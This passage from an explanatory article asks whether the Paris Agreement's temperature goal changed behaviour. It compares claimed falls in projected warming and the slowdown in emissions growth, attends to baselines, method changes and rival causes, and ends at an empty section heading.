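# Did the Paris temperature goal change emissions, investment and expectations?

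## The Paris goal and what would count as an effect

The Paris Agreement is an international treaty on climate change. Governments from nearly every country adopted it at a UN conference in Paris on 12 December 2015, and it came into force on 4 November 2016. Its central aim, the Paris temperature goal, is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. *The Paris Agreement*, an explainer from the UNFCCC, the UN body that runs the climate talks, lists 194 parties as of 27 January 2026. The United States, which had rejoined in February 2021 according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, left for the second time that day. The other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

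The parties still meet every year, with mixed results. At the latest meeting, in Antalya in November 2026, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main proposed text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) gives a full account. Whether the goal has changed what governments, firms and investors do is a separate question from whether the talks go well. It is hard to answer largely because it is hard to say what a change would look like.

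### What governments agreed

Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* contains the temperature goal and a less famous aim of making finance flows "consistent with a pathway towards low greenhouse gas emissions". Article 4 sets a corresponding goal for emissions. The parties aim for global emissions to peak as soon as possible and then fall fast, so that emissions and removals balance in the second half of the century, a state now called net zero. The article doesn't set a specific year for reaching net zero or assign a share to any country.

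Instead, each country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and files a new one every five years. Each plan should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Governments must also report their emissions and progress, and experts review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake".

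Under the Paris Agreement, a country that misses its own target faces no penalty. Article 15 requires the compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The previous treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, had stricter formal rules. According to OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, a country that missed its 2008–2012 target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and could not take part in emissions trading until it had done so. But Kyoto's targets applied mainly to developed countries.

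Governments can have a legal obligation even when there is no penalty for breaking it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe under the climate treaties. The judges held that governments have a binding duty to prepare and file NDCs, and only limited discretion over the content, because the plans taken together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. A government must make its best efforts to carry out its plan, but it does not have to guarantee the result. The judges also took 1.5°C to be the parties' primary goal, because of decisions the parties made after 2015. The opinion is not binding, but Carbon Brief's *ICJ* suggests that it could help those who press for stronger action or seek compensation in court.

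Filing records give some idea of what a duty without a penalty achieves. Torres Gunfaus, Deprez and Kauffmann (2025), in *Paris+10 diagnosis*, report that every party filed a first NDC by 2016. Only 75 filed the second by its deadline at the end of 2020, though 180 had done so by September 2024. For the third, 15 met the deadline of February 2025. So most governments file, and most file late. (The authors work at IDDRI, a French think tank that advised the French hosts of the 2015 conference, so they have a stake in the treaty's reputation.)

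The limit is also vague, because "well below" has no official definition, as Lamboll and Rogelj point out in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C*. Analysts usually interpret it as a probability of staying under 2°C, somewhere between 66% and 90%. In a climate model that reflects the science of 2015, a 66% chance corresponds to median peak warming of 1.83°C, an 83% chance to 1.63°C and a 90% chance to 1.54°C. Depending on the probability chosen, the limit can be not far below 2°C or practically the same as the 1.5°C goal.

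If the goal is defined as a probability of staying below 2°C, the amount of warming it allows can also rise as forecasts become more precise. The world could warm to just under 2°C and still have a 90% chance of staying below that limit. Lamboll and Rogelj would therefore define the goal by median warming instead, and they put the common readings at 1.65 to 1.8°C. Anyone who calls a company or a policy "Paris-aligned" has picked one of these readings, often without saying so.

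### The number, the treaty and climate policy

"Paris worked" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

- The number changed behaviour. Governments or firms did something they would not have done under the same treaty without 2°C or 1.5°C in it.
- The treaty changed behaviour. The NDCs, the five-year cycle, the reporting and the goal had an effect as a package.
- Climate policy changed behaviour. Carbon prices, subsidies and efficiency standards cut emissions, whether or not they owe anything to Paris.

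Evidence for the claim about policy is the easiest to find, and people regularly present it as evidence that the temperature goal had an effect. Torres Gunfaus and colleagues count 45 national framework laws on climate since the Agreement, compared with 19 before 2015. But the count doesn't show why parliaments passed these laws. A parliament that passed one in 2019 may have been responding to the 1.5°C goal, an NDC deadline or a domestic election.

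The claim about the number has a further problem for 2°C, because the figure long predates Paris. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces it to a passing remark by the economist William Nordhaus in the 1970s. The EU's Council of Ministers adopted 2°C as a standard in 1996, and in 2009 it appeared in statements by the G8 and in the Copenhagen Accord. So if behaviour changed in 2015, the 2°C figure alone is unlikely to be the cause. Paris added the word "well" to make the goal "well below 2°C", added the 1.5°C aim, and put both in a treaty.

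### How a goal without enforcement could work

One answer comes from game theory, in Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. This is an outcome that people who cannot bind one another converge on because each expects the others to. Jaeger and Jaeger illustrate it with a dozen strangers who are flown to Paris and win a million dollars each if they all meet on Sunday at noon. They will probably find each other under the Eiffel Tower. City speed limits work in a similar way, since 50 km/h is no more scientific than 47 but is easier to remember. Jaeger and Jaeger think that neither the science of catastrophes nor cost-benefit analysis singles out 2°C, but that it is justified as a focal point, and is a much better one than 1.5°C. They also expected the world to overshoot 2°C, but did not count this against the limit, just as speeding drivers do not count against a speed limit.

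The analogy is imperfect. The strangers all want to meet, whereas each government would rather the others made the expensive emissions cuts. And unlike a speed limit, a global temperature goal leaves open who should do what, as Jaeger and Jaeger concede. If the goal still works as a focal point, national targets should move towards a common benchmark over successive rounds of NDCs, or five to ten years. Governments should also make less effort when a big country defects. Exits, at least, had not spread by June 2025, when Torres Gunfaus and colleagues found that no other party had followed the United States out of the agreement. That could mean that the focal point is holding, or just that membership requires very little.

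Investors face a problem that fits the theory better. Mielke and Steudle (2017) model the choice between green and brown investment as a version of the stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes in which everyone does better if everyone picks the riskier option. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brown investment pays 3 whatever others do. A green one pays 4 if the rest of the market also goes green, which brings grids, suppliers and customers with it, and 0 if not. An investor who puts the chance of a green market at *p* expects 4*p* from going green, and so switches only when *p* is above 75%. A credible global goal that raises *p* from 70% to 80% would change the decision without any change in the law. One that raises it from 20% to 60% would leave the decision unchanged, despite the larger shift in expectations. Cheaper technology can also change the decision. If it raises the payoff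 of a lone green investment from 0 to 2, the switching point falls to 50%, and an investor who was at 60% all along goes green for reasons unrelated to Paris.

If investors took the goal as a signal, share prices should react first, within days, and only to the part of the news that was unexpected. Lending terms should change over months or years. New power plants and factories would come later still, because they take years to plan and build.

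A goal can also serve as a standard that critics and voters hold governments to. The OECD attributes the ever-stronger NDCs to peer pressure, and Lamboll and Rogelj note that interpretations of the goal now appear in court cases and parliamentary resolutions. This use of the goal can be traced, since a judgment that relies on 1.5°C will cite it. The effect should be uneven and strongest where people can sue a government or vote it out, and it should take years to appear because lawsuits are slow. A citation is still weak evidence of causation, because campaigners without a 1.5°C goal would presumably have sued over something else.

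The last route is through analysts' calculations. Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a temperature limit implies a budget for future emissions, and that budget plus a plausible rate of decline implies a date for reaching net zero. A finance ministry or a cement company can plan around that date in a way that it can't plan around a temperature. According to the 2023 stocktake, as the ICJ quotes it, limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot means cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 43% below their 2019 level by 2030 and 60% below by 2035, and reaching net zero carbon dioxide by 2050.

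This is probably the best case that the number itself had an effect, because a looser limit would have produced a later date. The timing should also be distinctive. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, published its special report on 1.5°C in 2018, so pledges made from then on should cluster around mid-century target dates, with little change visible in 2015. Emissions would respond later, if at all.

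### The world without Paris

Claiming that Paris had an effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the Agreement. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. Six weeks before the deal, the economist Scott Barrett wrote in slides for a symposium at the Collège de France (2015) that it would take perhaps a decade to know how countries had responded, and that even then "we won't have the 'counterfactual'". About a decade later, the OECD described the same difficulty. Some of the progress since 2015 might have happened anyway, and the progress from before 2015 might have continued, stalled or reversed without Paris. Progress that continued after 2015 at its old pace is therefore a success for the Agreement if it would otherwise have stalled, but shows no effect if it would have continued anyway.

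The usual way to estimate a treaty's effect is to compare its members with countries it did not affect. But almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, and three of the four now outside it make poor comparisons, because Libya and Yemen have been through civil wars and the United States was a party for much of the decade.

Paris was also expected, which makes its effect harder to measure. According to the ICJ, governments gave their negotiators a mandate in 2011 for a deal that would apply to all parties. Barrett's October slides already sketched the design, with a global target, nationally determined contributions and a review. People who expected the deal could act on it early, and the "before" data would include their response. Solar and wind power were already getting cheaper, which would have pushed investment toward them and emissions down even without a treaty.

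Researchers often account for such trends with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. The example below uses invented emissions figures.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in a treaty | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Countries outside it | 60 | 50 | −10 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the treaty's estimated effect is the members' whole fall of 20. But the outsiders' emissions fell by 10 without it, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −20 − (−10) = −10. This estimate assumes that the two groups were on parallel paths, so that the members' emissions would also have fallen by 10 without the treaty, though the groups can start at different levels.

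The estimate depends entirely on that assumption, and it can be too large or too small if the assumption is wrong. If the members' emissions were already falling faster before the treaty, the estimate wrongly counts that older trend as an effect of the treaty. The estimate is too small if the members started cutting early because they expected the treaty, which lowers the "before" figure, or if their demand made solar panels cheaper for the outsiders. The result also depends on the units. In percentages, the same four numbers give a fall of 20% against one of about 17%, and most of the effect disappears.

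### Four questions for any claimed effect

A typical claim, from the UNFCCC explainer, is that the years since the Agreement came into force "have already sparked low-carbon solutions and new markets". This may well be true. These questions apply to it and to any similar claim.

1. Compared with what? The explainer has no comparison at all. A good study has an unaffected group, or a forecast from before the deal, to stand in for the world without Paris.
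2. Measured how? "New markets" could mean sales, investment or press releases. Pledges are much cheaper to change than tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a result that holds in tonnes but vanishes in percentages is fragile.
3. Starting when? A share-price effect should show up within days of a surprise, and a bunching of net-zero dates only after 2018. If the change was under way in 2012, its cause is older than the Agreement, and probably older than anyone's expectation of it.
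4. Explained by what else? Cheaper technology is the main rival for almost everything here, followed by policies from before 2015 and by recessions. If the effect survives all of these, it remains to ask whether it belongs to the treaty as a whole or to the number in it.

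## Reading the fall in projected warming

People who think the Paris Agreement worked usually point first to the fall in projected warming. They argue that before 2015 the world was on course for 4°C or 5°C of warming by the end of the century, and that it is now on course for less than 3°C. Most analysts accept the current figure but disagree a lot about the earlier one, and the size of the apparent success depends on that earlier figure.

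### From policies to a temperature

To project warming in 2100, modellers first choose which climate policies to include. They feed these into an integrated assessment model. As Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains, this kind of model simulates the energy system and its emissions under assumptions about society, the economy and future technology costs. The model produces a path of emissions to 2100. The modellers then add up the carbon dioxide along the path and use a climate model to convert the total into a temperature. The estimate has a wide range because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is.

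The last step can be done roughly by hand. In the summary of its 2026 report, reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of emissions at current levels add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and about 0.1°C to peak warming. If emissions stay flat for the 75 years until 2100, they add 3,000 billion tonnes and another 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025), an annual assessment of governments' climate policies, puts warming so far at 1.3 to 1.4°C, so the total would be 2.8 or 2.9°C. If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero by 2100, they add half as much and warming ends up near 2.1°C. Real models also include methane and other gases, but their results are close to these.

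By the same arithmetic, lowering a projection by 1°C means cutting about 2,000 billion tonnes from future emissions, or 50 years' worth at today's rate. Most of those emissions lie decades ahead, so a projection can fall a long way before anything measurable changes.

Projections differ most in the first step, the choice of policies. In a no-policy baseline, modellers leave climate policy out and work out where economic growth and technology would lead on their own. In a current-policy projection they keep the policies that governments have and add none. (A pledge-based projection also counts announced targets, so it is usually lower still.)

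Even a projection based on "current policies" depends on the assumptions behind it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes two such scenarios. Its current policies scenario includes only policies already in law or in force, and its stated policies scenario adds firmly developed ones that are not in force yet, as Evans explains in *IEA* (2026). The first is also more cautious about how fast new technology can spread, according to the IEA's *Context and scenario design*, which adds that none of the scenarios is a forecast. In the 2025 edition, the first led to 2.9°C of warming and the second to 2.5°C, so one organisation's projections differed by 0.4°C because of the assumptions it chose.

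Estimates of future warming can also differ because they are quoted at different probabilities. In Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compared six groups' estimates and put UNEP's at 2.6°C. UNEP's own headline figure that year was 2.8°C, probably because UNEP prefers to quote the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while Hausfather was comparing central estimates. Comparing an earlier figure on one basis with a later figure on the other would introduce a false change of 0.2°C.

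### The rival starting points

Simon Stiell, who heads the UNFCCC, told the 2025 climate talks that without Paris the world would still be heading for warming "of up to 5 degrees", and that the curve was now below 3°C. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories* (Pielke, 2025) quotes the speech to attack it. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British think tank Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), uses a lower starting point and gives a fall from around 4°C to 2.6°C. The *Rhodium Climate Outlook*, by the US research firm Rhodium Group, starts from a range that the IPCC published shortly before the Agreement. The Climate Action Tracker compares its own estimates, most recently in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

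| Claim | Before Paris | Now | What the "before" figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiell, quoted by Pielke | Up to 5°C | Below 3°C | Apparently the top of a range of older emissions scenarios |
| ECIU | Around 4°C | 2.6°C | Unspecified, but close to a common view around 2010 |
| Rhodium Group | 2.5–7.8°C | 2.8°C (2.3–3.4°C) | The IPCC's range for a world with no additional efforts |
| Climate Action Tracker | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | Its own current-policy projection from October 2015 |

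The fall is about 2°C in Stiell's version, 1.4°C in ECIU's and 0.9°C in the tracker's, although all three end at nearly the same projected warming. Rhodium compares its range with the IPCC's, but the IPCC range covers 90% of possible outcomes and Rhodium's covers 67%, so some of the narrowing comes from reporting less of the distribution.

The figures in the "now" column are also uncertain. The central estimates that Hausfather collected range from 2.4°C to 2.9°C, and he warns that warming under current policies could reach 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Rhodium puts the chance of staying below 2°C at less than 5%.

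### Was the world ever heading for 5°C?

A UNFCCC chart shows two cones of future emissions. The upper cone shows where emissions were projected to go before Paris, and the lower one shows where they seem to be heading now. The UNFCCC credits the gap to policies under the Agreement. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees. He argues that the upper cone was a bad projection and the lower one is better informed, so the gap between them doesn't represent a reduction in warming.

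The mistake was mostly about coal, which emits more carbon dioxide per unit of energy than oil or gas. Many of the older scenarios, built from 2005 onwards, had very high emissions because they assumed that the world would burn more and more coal per person throughout the century. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi examined that assumption in 2017. By Pielke's account, they found that such a coal boom did not fit trends in the energy system and rested on an untested theory and on errors that forecasters had repeated for decades. Pielke concedes that this was debatable in 2017. In 2020 he, Ritchie and others compared the scenarios with actual emissions and near-term energy outlooks, and found the real path far below the coal-heavy ones.

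Some scientists who disagree with Pielke on much else agree with him about the worst scenario, RCP8.5, which leads to about 4.3°C by 2100, according to AEI's *when less warming means more fear* (2025). Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* explains that scientists chose it as a high-end case, at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines they had, though researchers often treated it as "business as usual". Other no-policy baselines in the same collection had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, which leads to about 2.7°C, the same as the tracker's latest current-policy figure. Some scenarios without climate policy therefore already implied about as much warming as is now expected. Comparing the top of that old range with today's central estimate will show a big improvement whatever governments do.

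The case against Pielke is that his argument benefits from hindsight. In the late 2000s and early 2010s, many experts believed that current policies led to around 4°C, as Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* points out. Some thought the baselines were too low. A 2008 paper with Pielke as lead author criticised modellers for assuming that emissions-saving progress would happen by itself, which it called "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst". So ECIU's 4°C is a fair description of what informed people expected, even if they were wrong.

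It is harder to say why the coal boom did not happen. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's work suggests that it was never going to, in which case nobody deserves credit for stopping it. But if governments prevented it, some of the apparent correction to the projections was a policy achievement. *Rethinking how we describe "business as usual" on climate change* (Axios, 2019) quoted analysts who partly supported this second view. They listed efforts over the previous decade to move away from coal among the reasons the highest pathways had become unlikely. Most of that decade came before Paris, so even if policy did prevent the boom, much of the credit would go to policies older than the Agreement.

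Pielke seems right about the 5°C figure. It is the high end of an old range of warming projections, but Stiell presented it as the outcome that Paris averted.

### One tracker, 2015 to 2026

The better defence of Paris starts from 3.6°C rather than 5°C. The Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6°C of warming under existing policies two months before the deal, and by 2025 that projection had fallen to 2.6°C. In the tracker's press release *little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025), Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, one of its partners, said Paris had sparked investment, innovation and reforms "that would simply not have happened without it". Climate Analytics, another partner, makes the same case in *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* (2025), and argues that if the Agreement did not exist, "we would need to create it".

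This comparison is much fairer than Stiell's because the same people produced both figures and both describe current policies. The tracker's estimate still has two weaknesses as a measure of Paris's effect.

The tracker's 3.6°C projection assumes that policy stayed where it stood in October 2015, so it doesn't show what would have happened without Paris. Governments had been adding climate policies for years before the Agreement and would presumably have added more, and solar panels would have kept getting cheaper. Warming without Paris would therefore probably have come out below 3.6°C, which would mean the treaty caused only part of the 0.9°C fall. However, some governments may have acted early because they expected the deal, which would have lowered the 3.6°C projection itself and hidden part of the treaty's effect. This seems unlikely to make up the difference, but the projections can't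 show whether it does.

Second, the tracker's method changed. The tracker notes under its chart of the decade that it keeps refining its methodology, so the changes in projected warming "cannot solely be attributed to target improvements or real-world action". Between 2015 and 2025 it adopted revised records of past emissions and new factors for converting methane and other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent. In a like-for-like comparison, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025) found a much smaller fall, from 2.6°C to 2.4°C.

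The figures below, from recent editions, give some idea of how much these revisions matter. They show projected warming by 2100 from the tracker, UNEP and the IEA's stated policies scenario.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |
| UNEP, current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| IEA, stated policies | 2.4°C | 2.5°C | At least 2.4°C |

From 2024 to 2025 the tracker's estimate fell slightly, UNEP's fell by 0.3°C and the IEA's rose. Rounding makes the tracker's drop look larger than it was, from 2.69°C to 2.64°C, and most of it came from a new method of extending China's emissions path to 2100. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also attributes 0.1°C of its fall to changes in method. In November 2026 the tracker's figure went back up to 2.7°C, which the tracker attributes mostly to "updated historical data and refined policy projections"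 rather than to major new policies.

A change of 0.1°C in one of these series is therefore close to meaningless. A change of 0.9°C is less likely to be noise, though revisions could still account for part of it.

### The stall since 2021

The tracker's figure was already 2.7°C in 2021. Nearly all of the fall happened in the first six years after Paris, and the tracker describes collective action in the five years since as "essentially stalled".

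This casts some doubt on the idea that the Agreement works through its five-year cycle. If governments turned each round's stronger targets into laws, the current-policy figure should fall a little after each round. Governments submitted the second round around 2020 and 2021 and the third in 2025 and 2026, but the figure has stayed flat. The tracker found that even if governments fully met the newest targets, for 2035, projected warming at the end of the century would barely change.

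But the flat projection since 2021 is also hard to explain by improving technology alone. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars kept improving after 2021, so if they were the only cause, the projection should have kept falling.

According to the tracker, two trends are cancelling each other out. Each year its analysts expect emissions to fall faster after the peak because of renewables and policy, but they also find that recent emissions were higher than they had projected. For China, the 2025 edition cites a strong rebound after the pandemic and growing demand from factories, including those that make electric cars. For India, it cites new coal plants and electricity used to cope with extreme heat. In several other countries, new governments have slowed or reversed climate policy, most drastically in the United States.

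If this is right, the bad news comes from data on past emissions, while the good news that offsets it comes from a less reliable forecast of how quickly emissions will fall. Each year the projection stays at 2.7°C in this way, it depends more on that forecast.

Big shocks seem to have little effect on the underlying trend, which is reassuring for those who believe in it. In 2026 the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, but Evans reports that the agency's main scenarios changed little. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, thinks the crisis is speeding up electrification. If he is right, that would push warming projections down in the next few years for reasons of energy security that have very little to do with Paris.

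### Dividing up the fall

If we measure from Stiell's 5°C to the tracker's 2.7°C, projected warming fell by 2.3°C. How much of that fall could Paris have caused?

The change of baseline accounts for 1.4°C of the fall, the difference between 5°C and the tracker's figure of 3.6°C in October 2015, before the Paris Agreement. This 1.4°C probably includes most of the coal error, since the extreme scenarios had the most coal. The remaining 0.9°C may also include some of it, if the tracker's long-range path in 2015 relied on similar assumptions.

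Revised data and models account for another part of the fall. In the years when the tracker and UNEP have estimated their effect, they raised or lowered projected warming by 0.1°C or less. Nobody seems to have added up these revisions for the whole period since 2015, so they could have mostly cancelled out or could explain a good share of the fall.

The rest of the fall comes from technology and policy, where there is strong evidence of real change. In 2015 the oil company BP expected the share of the world's electricity from sources other than fossil fuels to grow from 32% to 38% by 2035. The share had already passed 41% by 2024, according to ECIU, which also found that the world has more than four times as much solar power as forecasters predicted in 2015. UNEP notes that solar and wind have exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts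 predicted ten years ago. These are changes in the energy system itself rather than in how it is modelled, so they are real whether or not RCP8.5 was a plausible scenario.

These failed forecasts are weaker evidence that Paris had a "transformative global impact" than ECIU suggests. A warming forecast can prove too high because the treaty reduced emissions, or because the forecaster overestimated the future cost of solar panels. In the second case, 3.6°C would have been too high even without Paris. Projections can't separate these explanations, because modellers combine assumptions about technology costs and policies to produce a single temperature. Hausfather, an expert on these models, called the split between unrealistic old scenarios and real progress "an interesting debate" but did not try to resolve it.

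So the projections support a real improvement since 2015 of perhaps 0.2°C to 0.9°C, from all causes together. They don't separate out the effect of climate policy, let alone that of the Agreement or its temperature goal. Even 0.2°C matters, since it corresponds to about 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or ten years of emissions at the current rate. But the improvement is much smaller than the 2°C that Stiell credited to an "act of collective courage".

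### The loss of 1.5°C without overshoot

In October 2026 UNEP announced that exceeding 1.5°C is "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. The year 2024 was already above 1.5°C, but scientists judge the limit by an average over about two decades. The Climate Action Tracker expects that average to exceed 1.5°C around 2030.

Until now, the standard pathway to the goal was one with "no or limited overshoot", in which warming exceeds 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C before falling back. UNEP has concluded that this pathway is no longer available. In the best remaining scenario, governments start making deep cuts immediately, which gives the world a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of being back at 1.5°C or below by 2100. In the IEA's version of this scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades.

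Even this would require emissions to fall by 18% from their 2025 level by 2030 and by 45% by 2035. UNEP estimates that they would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035 if countries fully carried out their current pledges. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere over the century, roughly eight years of current emissions, and UNEP is not sure that this is possible.

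The goal may still have had an effect, since emissions might have been even higher without it. But the loss does rule out the strongest version of the focal-point story, in which governments converge on the path that the goal implies. The global stocktake's benchmark for 2030 required emissions to fall by 5% a year from 2019. They did not fall, and the required rate for the next ten years is now 5.7% a year, with a higher peak. Climate Analytics, which credits Paris with lowering expected warming by nearly 1°C, also estimates that too little action since 2015 has added about 0.1°C.

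The new pathway also makes old and new benchmarks hard to compare. Each year UNEP calculates an "emissions gap", the difference between where pledges would take emissions and where emissions would need to be. For 2035 the gap to the new 1.5°C pathway is 16 billion tonnes. Measured against the previous year's pathway, which assumed that cuts had started in 2020, it would have been 25 billion. The gap is 9 billion tonnes smaller because UNEP had to change the pathway, so reading the two figures as a trend would wrongly suggest progress. Labels have changed too. The Climate Action Tracker used to write of "Paris-compatible" pathways and now writes of "Paris-aligned" ones, in which warming peaks at around 1.7°C in the 2040s. A company that commits to a Paris-aligned plan in 2027 may be promising considerably less than one that used similar words in 2019.

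## Checking measured emissions for a change of pace

Unlike warming projections, the emissions of the past ten years don't depend on guesses about the rest of the century. If the Paris Agreement changed what people did, the world should have emitted less since 2015 than it would have without it. Emissions have grown more slowly, but part of the slowdown came before the Agreement. Researchers also disagree about whether emissions per dollar of output fell any faster. Much of that disagreement seems to come from their using different economic growth figures.

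### Three factors behind emissions

Analysts usually start with an identity, a formula that is true by definition:

emissions = population × output per person × carbon intensity

Population times output per person is total output, and multiplying that by carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output, gives total emissions. For small changes, the growth rate of emissions is roughly the sum of the growth rates of these three factors. If population grows by 1% a year and output per person by 2%, while carbon intensity falls by 2%, emissions grow by about 1% a year. For emissions to fall, carbon intensity would have to fall by more than about 3% a year.

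Carbon intensity is the usual place to look for an effect of climate policy, because few governments want smaller populations or lower incomes. "Realistically, carbon intensity is the only factor under some kind of policy control," the statistician Adrian Raftery said in a University of Washington press release. Using intensity also removes some of the noise from recessions, which reduce output as well as emissions. In 2020 fossil emissions fell by 5.7%, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's science agency. Output fell by 2.9%, according to Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, so intensity fell by only about 3%.

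But carbon intensity also falls for reasons unrelated to climate policy. People spend more on services as they get richer, and firms replace old machines with more efficient ones. Pielke (2026), in *Energy Transition*, splits intensity into the energy used per dollar of output and the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. He found that using less energy per dollar explains almost all of the decline over the past 35 years. Carbon dioxide per unit of energy, which falls when a country replaces coal with solar power, has barely changed.

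### Why the growth figures disagree

UNEP estimates that greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, as Carbon Brief reports. ECIU's *Ten Years Post-Paris* puts growth at 1.70% a year in the decade before Paris and 0.32% a year afterwards. A similar slowdown appears in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), from the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who publish a yearly count of carbon dioxide emissions.

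| Source | What it counts | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | All greenhouse gases | 1.7% (1990–2015) | 0.8% (since 2016) |
| ECIU | All greenhouse gases | 1.70% (decade before 2015) | 0.32% (since 2015) |
| Global Carbon Project | Carbon dioxide, including land use | 1.7% (2006–2015) | 0.3% (2016–2025) |

The "before" figures match almost exactly, but this is mostly a coincidence, because UNEP's covers 25 years and the others cover ten.

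The "after" figures from UNEP and ECIU are supposed to cover the same gases, but one is more than twice the other. Some of the gap comes from the end year. ECIU's data probably stop in 2023, because its total growth since Paris, just over 2.5%, would take eight years at 0.32% a year. Emissions rose 2.3% in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's account of UNEP's 2025 report. Adding that year to ECIU's total would raise its average to about 0.5% a year.

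The start year probably explains some of the rest. In 2015 a strong El Niño, the Pacific weather pattern that brings drought to Southeast Asia, dried out Indonesia's peatlands, and fires there released a huge amount of carbon dioxide. ECIU measures growth from that unusually high level, while UNEP starts a year later.

Press coverage can widen the contrast further. Stone's BusinessGreen article *'Brakes slammed': Global emissions growth has slowed drastically* compares growth of 1.17% since Paris with 18.4% in the decade to 2015. The 1.17% seems to be an eight-year total, so the periods differ in length. The figures also seem to cover different gases, since 1.17% over eight years matches ECIU's rate for carbon dioxide alone, 0.15% a year, while 18.4% over ten years matches its rate for all greenhouse gases.

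All of these sources show that growth slowed, but they are less helpful for dating the slowdown. Each splits the record at or near 2015, and comparing two averages will show a break wherever the record is divided. UNEP's 2025 report, which split the record by decade, put growth at 2.2% a year in the 2000s and less than 0.6% a year in the 2010s. If emissions had kept growing at 2.2% a year until 2015, they would have had to fall by about 1% a year in the second half of the decade to produce that average, and they did not fall. So a good part of the slowdown must have come before Paris.

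### Land use, the pandemic and China

Emissions from land-use change, mainly deforestation, are much harder to estimate than emissions from fossil fuels, and scientists often revise the estimates. The 2025 edition of the Global Carbon Project's count raised the historical land-use figures enough to lift total emissions noticeably above those in the previous five editions, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025).

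These emissions averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year in 2016–2025, about 21% less than in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The fall of roughly 1.3 billion tonnes, or 3% of all carbon dioxide emissions, took about 0.3 percentage points off annual growth over ten years. This is why total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year while those from fossil fuels and industry grew by about 0.6%. Less deforestation is a real cut, and some governments have worked hard for it, but the 0.6% is the relevant figure for any effect on power stations, cars and factories.

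Land use also makes single years misleading. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that it accounted for 53% of the rise in greenhouse gas emissions in 2024. In 2025, land-use emissions fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, which kept the total flat even though fossil emissions grew. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4%, largely because the conflict with Iran has cut oil use, but it expects fires linked to a new El Niño to push total carbon dioxide emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

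UNEP puts total 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, plus or minus 5.5 billion, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That margin is larger than the roughly 4 billion tonnes of growth since 2016. The trend is probably more reliable than this suggests, since much of the error is likely to be similar from year to year. Still, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points between two growth rates means very little.

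The pandemic lowered emissions growth after Paris for reasons unrelated to climate policy. World output grew by about 3% over 2020 and 2021 together, based on Worldometer's figures, compared with about 6% for two ordinary years. If emissions permanently lost a similar amount, that would take another 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points off their annual growth over a decade. The decade before Paris included the global financial crisis, but emissions fell by only 1.5% then.

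China matters more than either. Its fossil emissions grew by 6.7% a year from 2005 to 2014 and by nearly 2.5% a year over the following decade, according to the Global Carbon Project. China produced about a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide in the earlier decade and just over a quarter in the later one, so its contribution to global growth fell from about 1.3 percentage points a year to 0.7. This drop of about 0.6 points is over 40% of the global slowdown of 1.4 points.

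Pielke found that China's carbon intensity fell more slowly after Paris than before. If emissions growth dropped by about 4 percentage points, the identity implies that output growth dropped by even more. On those figures, China's emissions growth slowed because its economic growth did. Climate policy may still have kept emissions from growing faster, but it did not cause the slowdown that people credit to Paris.

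### A forecast from pre-Paris data

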